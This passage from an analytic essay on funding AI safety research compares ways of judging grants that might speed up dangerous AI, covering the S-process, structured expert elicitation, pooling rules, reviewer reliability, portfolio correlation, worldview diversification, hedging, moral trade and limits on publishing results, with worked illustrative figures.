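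A single foundation seems to avoid the curse, since a project has only one place to apply. In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), the recommender who criticized the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists this as a possible advantage of foundations. For dual-use research, it is also useful that foundations can discuss sensitive information in private, keep someone responsible for each grantee from year to year, and make grants conditional on a team doing or not doing something in particular.

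However, a central funder benefits from averaging only if it consults several people. Coefficient Giving typically relies on the investigator and one other person. If two independent reviewers with the errors assumed above must both approve a project, they pass 2.5% of projects worth −1, but only 71% of those worth +1. A rejected team would then have no other funder to apply to. If the two reviewers share a worldview, the figures are closer to the 16% and 84% for a single reviewer.

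Staff at the same foundation may also hesitate to contradict one another. Habryka, replying to the same post, argued that they share a reputation with the donor, which gives them a reason to appear united, whereas recommenders with different worldviews criticize each other's evaluations. The critic doubted this, arguing that recommenders compete for the donor's money and have a strong incentive to say what the donor wants to hear. Both incentives are plausible, and neither side offered evidence about which is stronger.

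Mowshowitz expects that new donors will by default give to large, cautious organizations that redistribute their money, make correlated mistakes and miss small or strange opportunities. The table of rules above leaves out this problem because it is based on the assumption that all reviewers judge every project equally well. Suppose instead that one specialist correctly values an unusual project at +3, and five others who do not understand it value it at −1. The average is about −0.3, so a committee would refuse the project, but the S-process would fund it.

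But the specialist might equally be the one who sees the danger. If five reviewers rate a project at +1 and a sixth, the only one who understands it, correctly rates it at −3, the average is about +0.3, and both the committee and the S-process would fund it. The S-process lets a lone enthusiast act, but a lone objector can only argue and add an asterisk. This imbalance does little harm if the worst a project can do is fail, but the objector's knowledge may be as valuable as the enthusiast's when research might bring dangerous AI closer.

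A funder could keep individual choice for most grants and add a separate check for harm. Each reviewer would state, apart from the curve, whether a project could do serious damage and how. A single warning would not block the grant, but the funder would not pay until someone with the power to refuse the grant had read the explanation. In the example of projects X and Y, requiring two supporters for every grant would not have stopped X, because Ben also gave it a positive value. The decision would depend on why Cleo chose −20, which the S-process does not require anyone to find out.

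## Asking experts for probabilities and effect sizes

Cleo's −20 could mean that she thinks a small harm is almost certain or that a disaster is unlikely but possible. Her colleagues cannot tell which from the number alone. Structured elicitation splits such a judgement into parts, asks several people about each part separately and records their reasons. It takes longer than drawing a curve, and it works best on questions that can eventually be answered.

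### From a project to a set of questions

The foundation first defines specific outcomes the project might lead to, with a date for each, because two experts could agree that the three-person team's work "improves safety" and mean different things. A good outcome might be that, within two years, a company that trains leading models uses the deception probe in its release checks. A bad outcome might be that, in the same period, such a company uses the team's explanation of why larger models learn faster to train a stronger model.

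Each expert then works alone to estimate how likely each outcome is with and without the grant, and how much good or harm it would do. The foundation shares the answers and reasons anonymously, the experts revise their estimates, and the foundation combines them.

The rounds of revision come from the Delphi method, which *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes as a way of moving a group towards consensus. The method requires someone to run the rounds and experts who will answer at least twice. Colson and Cooke's main worry about methods that rely on interaction is group dynamics. An expert who fears the project will cause harm may give way simply because nobody else agrees, so the foundation should keep the first answers as well as the last.

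Asking experts about each probability and effect size separately can show where they disagree. Suppose six experts assess the team's project (all figures are illustrative). They all expect a 50% chance of a benefit worth 24 units, or 12 units on average. They also agree that the project would do 40 units of harm if a company used the finding to train a stronger model. But four of them put the chance of a company doing this at 5%, and two put it at 65%. The four therefore value the grant at 12 − 2 = +10, and the two value it at 12 − 26 = −14. They disagree only about how readily companies adopt such findings. The grant would break even if the chance were 30%.

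### How the pooling rule decides the grant

The foundation still has to turn four estimates of +10 and two of −14 into one decision.

| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4 × 10 − 2 × 14) ÷ 6 = +2 | Fund |
| Median | +10 | Fund |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | (3 × 10 − 14) ÷ 4 = +4 | Fund |
| Worst view | −14 | Refuse |
| Mean, counting each pessimist twice | (4 × 10 − 4 × 14) ÷ 8 = −2 | Refuse |

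If the foundation requires a grant to be worth at least +5, this one passes only when the foundation uses the median. The median would stay at +10 even if the two pessimists said −14,000, so it is a poor choice when a grant might cause a disaster. The mean reflects the size of the harm, and would be zero if both pessimists said −20. Using the worst view lets any single expert block a grant, and consulting more experts can lower the estimate but never raise it.

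Science agencies usually average reviewers' scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader suggest in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging makes agencies too conservative, because novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Some funders might therefore favour proposals that divide reviewers. They should first find out why some reviewers gave low scores, because dangerous proposals divide reviewers too.

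The split is more useful to the foundation than the average, because the average doesn't show whether there is a dispute to settle. Six experts who all said +2 would produce the same mean. If the foundation treats the split as odds of two to one, the grant has a two-thirds chance of being worth +10 and a one-third chance of being worth −14. If the foundation could learn which group was right before deciding, it would refuse the grant if it was harmful, and its expected gain would rise from 2 units to 6.7. Settling the dispute is therefore worth up to 4.7 units, more than twice as much as the grant itself.

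### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how uncertain they are. Experts answer the questions that matter to the decision, along with calibration questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure half the time and below the high figure 95% of the time.

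On ten calibration questions, the true value should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about once. Such an expert would have only a 7% chance of missing three or more times, a 1% chance of missing four or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The method uses a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since putting a proportion somewhere between 3% and 90% gives little information. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cutoff. Accuracy scores vary much more than narrowness scores, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

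Researchers used the method in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, and that the weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. Weights could easily reverse the decision about the team's grant, because the mean turns negative once each pessimist counts for more than about 1.43 times as much as each optimist.

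A safety funder would need calibration questions that test relevant knowledge. It might ask how many of last year's best-known interpretability papers a leading developer cited in its own technical reports. Good answers are a reason to trust an expert's judgement about adoption, but a much weaker reason to trust their judgement about whether earlier adoption leads to catastrophe. Colson and Cooke consider expert judgement most suitable for quantities that someone could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They also note that there may be no predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, as the harm from a published finding does.

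### The Federation of American Scientists' pilot

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has adapted elicitation for choosing research grants. In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin (2023) calculate a project's expected value in the usual way but ask reviewers to estimate each part of the calculation separately. For each outcome, reviewers would estimate its probability with and without the grant, its scientific impact and its social impact.

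The pilot tested the method on five proposals in the life sciences, each for a new nonprofit that would receive about $50 million over five years. The organizers worked with the applicants to define two milestones per proposal. The organizers dropped the question about what would happen without funding because they assumed nobody else would do the work. This left three questions per milestone, or 30 in all. The forecasting platform Metaculus hosted the questions as a public tournament. Three of its professional forecasters took part, along with subject experts the federation had identified.

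Wu and Dworkin described the method while the pilot was still running, before it had results. A forecast of what a project would achieve with funding can't be checked if nobody funds it. If somebody does, checking is still slow, and a panel of experts has to judge the impact afterwards. Wu and Dworkin also expected difficulties with grantees who are free to change their plans, because reviewers would have to consider many more outcomes. The pilot left out questions about the value of negative results to reduce reviewers' work.

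The method cannot yet represent a harmful project. Reviewers score impact from 1 to 10, and each extra point doubles the impact, so even the lowest score stands for a small benefit. A safety funder would have to list harmful outcomes as separate milestones and ask for a harm score on the same doubling scale. It would also have to convert the scores into ordinary units before subtracting harm from benefit. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of a benefit that scores 7 and a 5% chance of a harm that scores 10. Multiplying the scores by the probabilities gives 3.5 − 0.5 = +3, and the harm looks minor. But a score of 7 stands for 128 units and a score of 10 for 1,024, so the true balance is 64 − 51 = +13. If the chance of harm were 10%, the balance would be −38.

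The funder would also need to put back the question about what would happen without the grant. If the chance of harm is 10% with the grant and 8% without it, the grant accounts for only about 20 of the 102 units of expected harm.

### How far reviewers agree

Research on ordinary grant review gives some idea of how reliable such estimates are likely to be. Researchers often measure reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, and commonly call 0.75 good. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. At those values, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

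Hesselberg and colleagues' own data cover 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, where reliability averaged between 0.50 and 0.65. Lasting differences between reviewers, such as a habit of disagreeing with everyone, explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder would gain little by replacing a few eccentric reviewers. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than the others. The researchers expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help only a little.

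A trial at the Volkswagen Foundation shows that low agreement among reviewers can change which proposals are chosen. The foundation had the same 140 proposals assessed by its usual expert panel and by the applicants, who reviewed one another. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel chose eleven proposals and the applicants chose ten, but only three were on both lists. About ten applicants scored each proposal. When the researchers repeatedly resampled those scores, only about half of the ten winners won again on average.

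Tom Stafford, one of the trial's researchers, argues in his commentary *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking. He guesses that reviewers applied different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about impact or the ways a project might fail. He suggests that they might agree more readily on which projects have critical flaws than on which are best. If so, asking reviewers separately about serious harm may produce more consistent answers than asking for an overall score, though a hidden capabilities externality is harder to spot than a bad method.

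Some of the lowest reliability estimates may exaggerate the problem. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several earlier studies covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, which were bound to be hard to tell apart. Researchers who used the full range found reliabilities of at least 0.6. But funders mostly need help with the close decisions. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes a reanalysis of US National Institutes of Health grants in which scores helped to identify the top 2% but were almost no help in predicting which of the other proposals in the top fifth would do well.

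Even when reviewers agree, they may all be making the same mistake. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the average of six experts is only as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent ones, and the average of a hundred is still less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

### What surveys of AI experts have asked

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed survey of AI safety priorities, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so. For each area, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements: that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The two average ratings were multiplied to get a "promise" score. The survey had no question about whether the research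 itself could cause harm, so a respondent who strongly disagreed with the first statement lowered the score by the same amount whether they thought the research useless or dangerous.

The top-ranked area was forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow. It scored 21.25 out of 25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. One respondent worried that the dual-use capabilities this research would enable might offset its safety benefits. Funders need this judgement, but the respondent gave it in a written comment, and the survey had no way to include it in the ranking.

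Respondents also chose categories that matched their own expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues had recruited many of them for their leading papers in those areas. All but one respondent judged at least one area both important and tractable. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether people favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues present the results as one piece of evidence among many.

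*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compared 16,636 evaluations at the Novo Nordisk Foundation with the later publications, citations and wider influence of the projects it funded. Only scores from reviewers who knew a proposal's subject well predicted success. These specialists' poor scores were accurate, but their very good scores contained large errors. A safety funder might therefore take a specialist's warning more seriously than a specialist's enthusiasm. But a poor score at the foundation meant that a reviewer expected a project to achieve little, so the study did not test whether specialists can foresee harm.

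Other surveys have asked about harm from AI itself. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 risks both if organizations carry on as usual and if they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They expected those efforts to make harms less severe, but still gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. A funder could use the same design to ask experts for the risk with and without a particular line of safety research. No published survey seems to have done this and let experts answer that the research would make things worse.

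### Background beliefs and questions nobody can settle

Experts may give opposite answers about a grant because they disagree about AI in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and they differed on how important safety work is. Someone in the first camp may see little use for a deception probe, however good it is.

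A higher estimate of AI risk makes a grant look worse only if the expert thinks the grant raises that risk on balance. Suppose, for illustration, that a grant reduces the existing risk of catastrophe by 2% but increases it by 3% by speeding up development. An expert who puts the risk at 20% will expect the grant to add 0.2 percentage points, and one who puts it at 1% will expect it to add 0.01. They disagree only about how much harm it does. The second expert could still judge the grant good overall if they also think that faster AI would bring large economic or medical benefits. The foundation can separate these beliefs by asking each expert for the overall risk, the percentage by which the grant would change it, and the value of getting AI sooner if no catastrophe occurs.

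Later events won't show whether most of these answers were right. If the world gets through the next thirty years safely, the two pessimists could still have been right that the grant raised the risk. If a catastrophe happens, nobody could trace it to a $600,000 project. Experts therefore get no feedback to help them improve, and a funder cannot learn whom to trust.

Researchers can check shorter-term predictions. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of near-term accuracy in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and that November it introduced a panel of AI experts that it plans to consult over time. Researchers can use such records to judge who understands the pace of AI, but not whose estimate of extinction risk is right, since someone could predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be badly wrong about what powerful AI will do. For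 the team's grant, the foundation could still learn a good deal from forecasts of how companies will use the finding, because the six experts disagreed about this.

### Whether AI forecasters can help

AI systems can also make shorter-term predictions of this kind. Metaculus has run tournaments comparing their accuracy with that of professional forecasters, and the results can help a funder decide which systems to consult.

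A funder could ask AI forecasters dozens of questions about every proposal, including proposals too small to justify six experts' time. For example, it could ask whether a developer will cite the work within a year, or whether another team will publish the same result first. It could also have one AI system argue that the project will do harm and ask the human reviewers to respond.

Good results in such a tournament would not show that AI can judge whether a grant raises the risk of catastrophe, because a tournament can only score questions whose answers become known. Six answers from similar models are also not six independent opinions. A funder might not want to give details of an unpublished dual-use result to the models' developers, since they may be the companies that would use it.

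### The dispute over informal judgement

Most AI safety funders use less elaborate methods than these. In 2025, the head of an advocacy group that several of them had turned down complained that they relied on intuition, published no scoring rules and sent rejections without any numbers. He wanted them to score projects against written criteria, as many government and private funders do, and to estimate how much each project would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He accepted that grantmakers should be able to overrule the scores if they explained why.

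In reply, one grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund said they had come to think that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly had to make qualitative best guesses. A second said that the fund has no universal criteria because it deliberately employs people with different principles. Another concern was that applicants would chase whatever the funder measured, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Funders also have trouble finding qualified people who want to make grants full-time. The critic answered that even rough estimates would reveal large differences between projects, and that funders who could not make them had little basis for choosing one project over another.

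The practice is less informal than the criticism implies. The Long-Term Future Fund has scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, which has varied between 2.0 and 2.9. Unlike the scales in the science pilot and the survey of priorities, this one lets reviewers record harm, but only down to −5. If five reviewers score a project at +5 and a sixth, who expects a disaster, scores it at −5, the average is 3.3 and the project passes. Open Philanthropy has also made internal forecasts about its grants, although Wu and Dworkin report that these did not directly influence its funding decisions.

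The studies of grant review only partly support the critic. The Norwegian funders' reviewers disagreed a good deal even though they had written criteria and numerical scales, so a scoring sheet will not by itself make reviews of AI safety grants reliable. It would, however, record what each reviewer expected, so that colleagues could question those expectations and later compare them with events.

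The full procedure is not worth the trouble for every grant. Colson and Cooke make the general point that there may be little reason to quantify uncertainty that would hardly affect the decision. A funder could instead ask a few reviewers for quick estimates of benefit and harm, and call in more experts only if the reviewers disagree about which is larger. If six experts each spent two days on the three-person team's proposal at $1,000 a day (an illustrative rate), their advice would cost $12,000, or 2% of the grant.

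## Spreading money across a portfolio of grants

Even after consulting experts, a foundation may think a grant only slightly more likely to do good than harm. It could still hope to do good overall by making many such grants. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who doubted that any action had more than a 60% or 70% chance of being net positive compared this approach to flipping many coins, each slightly biased towards heads, where heads adds one unit of good and tails takes one away. With enough independent flips, the total is almost certain to be positive, but the grantmaker did not think grants were independent.

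### A hundred biased coins

Suppose each coin has a 60% chance of landing heads (all the figures for coins are illustrative). A flip is then worth +0.2 on average, and a hundred flips are worth +20. The variance of one flip, a measure of how widely its results spread around the average, is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If every pair of grants has a correlation of ρ, the variance for n grants is:

variance of the total = 0.96 × n × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

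A correlation of 0 means the grants' results are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they all succeed or fail together. The table assumes that the total follows a bell curve.

| Correlation between each pair | Expected total of 100 grants | Standard deviation | Chance of a positive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.1 | +20 | 32 | 73% |
| 0.3 | +20 | 54 | 64% |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred grants give about as much protection as three independent ones. Making a thousand grants instead would raise the chance of a positive total by less than one percentage point.

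Safety grants are correlated mainly because they are based on the same theory of how AI goes wrong. A foundation that expects future models to deceive people might pay for probes, tests of deception, and scholarships in both fields. If the greater danger is that companies will race ahead as soon as their models look trustworthy, all three could increase the risk.

Suppose the foundation's theory has a two-thirds chance of being right. Each grant has a 79% chance of doing good if the theory is right and a 22% chance if it is wrong. Overall, each grant then has a 60% chance of doing good, and the outcomes of any two grants have a correlation of 0.3. A hundred such grants will almost certainly do good in total if the theory is right and harm if it is wrong, so funding them all is in effect a single bet on the theory, with a two-thirds chance of success.

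The grantmaker suggested that people with few chances to act could think of themselves as voters, whose choices matter collectively even if each one matters little. This helps someone who can make only a few grants, unless everyone in the community acts on the same mistaken theory.

One terrible grant can also outweigh the rest. Suppose each of the hundred independent grants also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing an extra 100 units of harm. The expected total falls to +10, and the chance of a positive total to about 89%. If the chance of that extra harm is 1 in 500 per grant, the expected total is zero, but the chance of a positive total is still about 80%.

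Making more grants does not help if the average grant is harmful. If each grant has a 45% chance of doing good and a 55% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, a hundred independent grants have only about a 16% chance of doing good overall.

### Why a funder might spread its money

The most straightforward reason to diversify is that the returns on each project fall as it receives more money. A funder might also diversify because it dislikes risk or wants to give some weight to several worldviews, meaning sets of beliefs about what matters and how to achieve it. A funder who cares only about expected value has just the first reason. Correlation between grants does not change their expected total value, so this funder values the programme with a 98% chance of doing good and the one with a 64% chance equally.

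Even falling returns hardly matter to a small donor. *The one charity theorem*, a short mathematical proof, calculates the value of a donation by multiplying each charity's share by the good one more dollar would do there, then adding the results. The total is largest when all the money goes to the charity where one more dollar would do the most good. The proof works because a small donation barely changes how much good the next dollar would do, but a foundation that spends $1 billion a year changes this a great deal.

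Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that in fields such as AI risk, ten times as much money might achieve only twice as much. He gave the example of ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a standard budget does five units of good in the best worldview and one in each of the others, putting ten budgets into the best would achieve 2 × 5 = 10 units, while giving one to each would achieve 5 + 9 = 14. The argument fails if the best option is hundreds of times better than the rest.

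Funders who dislike risk have a different reason to spread their money. As an illustration, suppose a foundation has $2 million for two research projects whose results are independent. Each million has a 60% chance of doing 3 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 2 units of harm.

| Use of the $2 million | Possible totals | Expected value | Chance of net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to one project | +6 (60%), −4 (40%) | +2 | 40% |
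| Half to each | +6 (36%), +1 (48%), −4 (16%) | +2 | 16% |

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a way of valuing gambles that starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, which can get less weight than its probability. If the foundation squares those probabilities, funding one project is worth −4 + 0.6² × 10 = −0.4, so it would turn the project down. Splitting the money between the two projects is worth −4 + 0.84² × 5 + 0.36² × 5, or about +0.2, so it would fund both. If the two projects always succeeded or failed together, splitting the money would make no difference.

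Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others. Karnofsky points out that a charity that achieves nothing suffers no special penalty like bankruptcy. Nobody could make up for human extinction later, but a careful funder has already counted that in the size of the harm, so it isn't an extra penalty either. These replies are persuasive for a funder who aims to reduce catastrophic risk, but not for someone with a moral aversion to having done harm.

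Donors may also learn from giving to several projects. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several reasons for spreading donations, including new evidence that changes a donor's mind. A funder who cares only about expected value can accept this reason because it is a form of diminishing returns, in which the first grant in an area provides information that the tenth does not. But small trial grants mostly show whether a team is competent, and rarely show whether its success reduces or raises the risk from AI.

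### Worldview diversification

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has used worldview diversification for about a decade. *Worldview Diversification*, its current description of the approach, names four worldviews, each with a different priority: measurable gains in health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and including animals. The foundation divides large sums among them according to how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula. It thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on a single area.

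The main argument has changed over time. In 2016 Karnofsky began with expected value, and then imagined people with different values bargaining before they knew who would be rich. They might agree that anyone with a vast fortune should put some of it into everyone else's favourite causes. On his figures, the rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have achieved, while the other causes would gain far more. His 2018 *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* proposed dividing money into "buckets" for different worldviews, with "fairness agreements" between them. The foundation now thinks its strongest argument is that worldviews may have no common scale on which to compare them.

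Dividing money among worldviews does little to solve the problem of correlated AI safety grants. Almost all of them belong to the worldview concerned with catastrophes, so they can all do harm together if its theory of AI risk is wrong. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to the recommendations of GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective global health charities. That money can do a lot of good whatever effect the safety grants have, but it does not make those grants less likely to speed up AI.

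To protect against a mistaken theory, a funder would need to spread money across different theories of AI risk. It could support some people who expect models to deceive their developers, some who mainly fear misuse, and some who fear a concentration of power. The S-process's fairness and freedom tracks partly do this. However, people who expect a grant to do harm also want others not to make it, and giving them a share of the budget does not prevent others from funding it with theirs.

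### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026, the research organization Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which takes a quantitative approach to this kind of diversification. It passes donations to other funds, including GiveWell's, three for animal welfare, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI and nuclear weapons. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000.

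According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, researchers simulate each fund's effects thousands to millions of times. They then give the fund a single score under each worldview, based on that worldview's assumptions about risk, the distant future and how much animals matter. The model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives money. Rethink Priorities does not know the best way to combine the worldviews, so it uses a weighted average of six methods, down from nine at launch.

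Some worldviews in the model penalize funds for a chance of doing harm or having no effect. Some exclude effects in periods so distant that any guess about whether they are good or bad would be arbitrary. When the fund launched, staff at Rethink Priorities explained that someone with a very risk-averse worldview might avoid some catastrophic-risk funds entirely because those funds have a high enough chance of increasing the risk.

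Other worldviews give less weight to the best simulated outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* demonstrates one rule for doing this, which counts outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile in full. An outcome at the 98th percentile counts about a fifth as much, one at the 99th counts 1% as much, and those from the 99.9th up count for nothing. The table shows how the rule changes the scores in an example that gives weight to the distant future and none to animals. Scores are in units of roughly one year of human life.

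| Fund | Score using expected value | Score when distrusting the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's score goes from very good to very harmful, even though the evidence about it hasn't changed, because the rule shrinks the best outcomes but not the worst. If a fund has a 2% chance of +100 and a 1% chance of −100 (illustrative figures), its expected value is +1, but ignoring the best 2% of outcomes makes it about −1. The negative score therefore shows that the fund's value depends on rare successes and that the simulations include serious harm, not that the fund usually does harm. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 97.5% threshold is a judgement call.

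The way the model combines worldviews matters just as much. In another example, a worldview that discounts the best outcomes has a weight of 80%, and one that uses expected value has 20%. If the model divides $10 million by weight and allocates each share according to its worldview, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the model averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because its positive score is so large that even a fifth of it outweighs the rest.

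Averaging would also give the AI fund a score of about −2 × 10³¹, so an objection to that fund would count heavily. When each worldview spends its own share, an objection has no more effect than Cleo's −20 had in the S-process.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that the model treats all falling returns alike, whether extra money makes a project less likely to succeed or more likely to backfire. That distinction matters for dual-use research. The model also does not fully capture how one grantee's conduct affects the others. Rethink Priorities thinks this may matter most for AI policy, where several groups try to influence the same governments and one group's mistake can damage them all. And because the model scores whole funds, the three-person team's foundation cannot use it to decide whether to pay for the last $200,000.

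### Hedging a grant that may speed up AI

Diversification usually means looking for grants whose results are unrelated. A hedge is a grant that does the most good in situations where another does harm. Suppose a foundation wants to fund interpretability research but fears that companies may quickly use the findings to build stronger models. If they do, AI is probably advancing quickly anyway, and protecting models from theft is more valuable. The table compares a security grant with a campaign to keep interpretability findings secret (all figures are illustrative).

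| Grant | Companies are slow to use findings (70%) | Companies are quick to use findings (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Security work | +1 | +12 | +4.3 |
| Research and security | +11 | −8 | +5.3 |
| Secrecy campaign | −9 | +18 | −0.9 |
| Research and secrecy | +1 | −2 | +0.1 |

The security grant cuts the loss in the bad case from 20 to 8 and does no harm in the good case. The secrecy campaign cuts the loss further, but it also keeps the findings from the people who would use them for safety, so the foundation would be paying for two projects that cancel each other out.

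A good hedge has to work in time. If the fear is that AI will arrive early, a university programme that takes ten years to produce its first graduates will come too late in the case it is meant to cover. The hedge also has to be large enough, which here means about 1.7 times as much security work to cover the whole loss, assuming returns do not fall. Finally, the hedge must not depend on the theory behind the first grant, as a second deception probe would.

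Preparedness can meet these conditions. Staff at Rethink Priorities suggested that wider access to protective equipment may remain useful however AI develops, since some of the worst outcomes from AI involve biological threats. Stockpiled masks would be useful in a pandemic even if the people who planned the stockpile had misunderstood language models.

A foundation can misuse hedging to justify a bad grant. If the research had an expected value of −1, funding it alongside security work would give a total of +3.3, but security work alone would be worth +4.3. The research has to be worth funding in its own right. Even if the research were worth +1, a foundation that cares only about expected value would do better to spend the same money on more security work until the returns on that work fell.

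The exception is protective work that makes the research itself less harmful. If better security cut the research's harm from 20 to 10, the research would be worth +4 instead of +1. The same reduction could turn a slightly harmful project into a good one. This works only if the security is in place before the findings spread, which is a reason to fund it first.

### When funders pay for opposite things

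A secrecy campaign is more likely to come from a second funder who thinks the research is dangerous. Each funder then spends money partly to undo the other's work. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes two colleagues who each plan to donate $1,000, one to a gun rights campaign and the other to a gun control campaign. Both would rather see $2,000 go to Oxfam than $1,000 to each side, so they agree to give to Oxfam instead.

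The deal can work even if each side thinks its own campaign is more effective. Suppose each donor believes that the opposing $1,000 donation cancels half the effect of their own. Without a deal, each thinks the two donations together do as much good as $500 given to their own side. With a deal, Oxfam gets $2,000, so both gain if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign. In general, if the opposing donation cancels a share k of the benefit, a dollar to the compromise charity must do more than (1 − k) ÷ 2 times as much good as a dollar to the campaign.

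A research grant is harder to offset than a campaign donation, because a finding can't be made secret again once it is published. A funder who objects to the grant may therefore have to offer something extra. Suppose Ana wants to give $100,000 to project X. She values each dollar given to X at 10 and each dollar given to security work at 6. Cleo values a dollar given to X at −20, a dollar given to security work at 5, and a dollar given to her own favourite project at 7. Ana thinks Cleo's favourite project is worthless. These values are illustrative and stay the same however much each project gets.

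Cleo could offer to move $80,000 of her $100,000 to security if Ana moves all of hers there. Both would prefer this deal, because Ana estimates that it would raise the total from 1 million units to 1.08 million, and Cleo estimates that it would raise the total from −1.3 million to 1.04 million.

In such deals, each side must be able to check that the other has kept its promise, which is fairly easy when grants are published. Each must also believe that the other would have made the opposing grant without the deal. Otherwise, a funder could announce a reckless project just to get paid for dropping it. It helps that the few dozen people who make AI safety grants know one another's records, but new donors have no track record.

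*Counterfactual Trust*, a post about moral trade, points out that even fully funding the compromise project may free up other funders' money for things one side dislikes. In AI safety, for example, the largest foundation might have paid for the security work anyway and could then spend the savings on project X.

The website Repledge planned something similar for the 2012 American presidential election. It would match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send the matched money to charity. Ord reports that it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about campaign finance law. He suggested that a site for other causes could let donors set their own rates, for example by offering to cancel each dollar of their donation against 80 cents pledged to the other side.

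Two AI safety funders often want the same outcome and disagree about facts, so unlike Ord's colleagues, who disagree about values, they can pay for a study of the question that divides them. If Ana and Cleo disagree only about how quickly companies would use the findings from project X, splitting the cost of a study on that question may be worth more to both than funding a project that each considers second best.

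## Setting conditions on grants that might do harm

A funder that cannot offset a grant's possible harm with another grant may still be able to reduce that harm by changing the terms. The terms can limit who sees the results, delay part of the money or give the funder a say in how the grantee behaves. They can make a harmful grant worthwhile, but they also remove some of the benefit, and most work only if the researchers cooperate.

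### Limiting who sees the results

In their 2023 post on interpretability, Hobbhahn and Chan ranked the ways to release a finding by how many people would see it. The narrowest is a private document for a few trusted colleagues. The wider ones are a post on an AI safety forum, a public preprint and a paper at a major conference. They advised researchers to publish widely unless a finding could greatly advance AI capabilities. In that case, they recommended starting with a small circle, because nobody can take back a publication.

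The table applies these levels to the three-person team's plan to explain why larger models learn faster. Suppose the explanation would do 10 units of good if every safety researcher could use it, and 20 units of harm if a company used it to train a stronger model (all figures are illustrative).

| Circulation | Benefit kept | Chance that a company uses it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | 10 | 60% | −2 |
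| Public preprint | 9 | 55% | −2 |
| Forum post | 7 | 35% | 0 |
| Private document | 4 | 10% | +2 |

The foundation should pay for this work only if the team keeps the explanation private. The deception probe should have different terms. If its possible harm is 2 units and the other figures are the same, a conference paper is worth +8.8 and a private document only +3.8. Requiring secrecy for the whole grant would therefore lose much of the probe's value.

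Keeping findings private sacrifices much of their benefit because outsiders cannot build on them or spot mistakes. Young researchers also need publications to get jobs, and a field that publishes little attracts fewer of them. But Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct safety benefit came from a fairly small community, so sharing findings with a well-chosen group might preserve more of the benefit than is assumed in the table.

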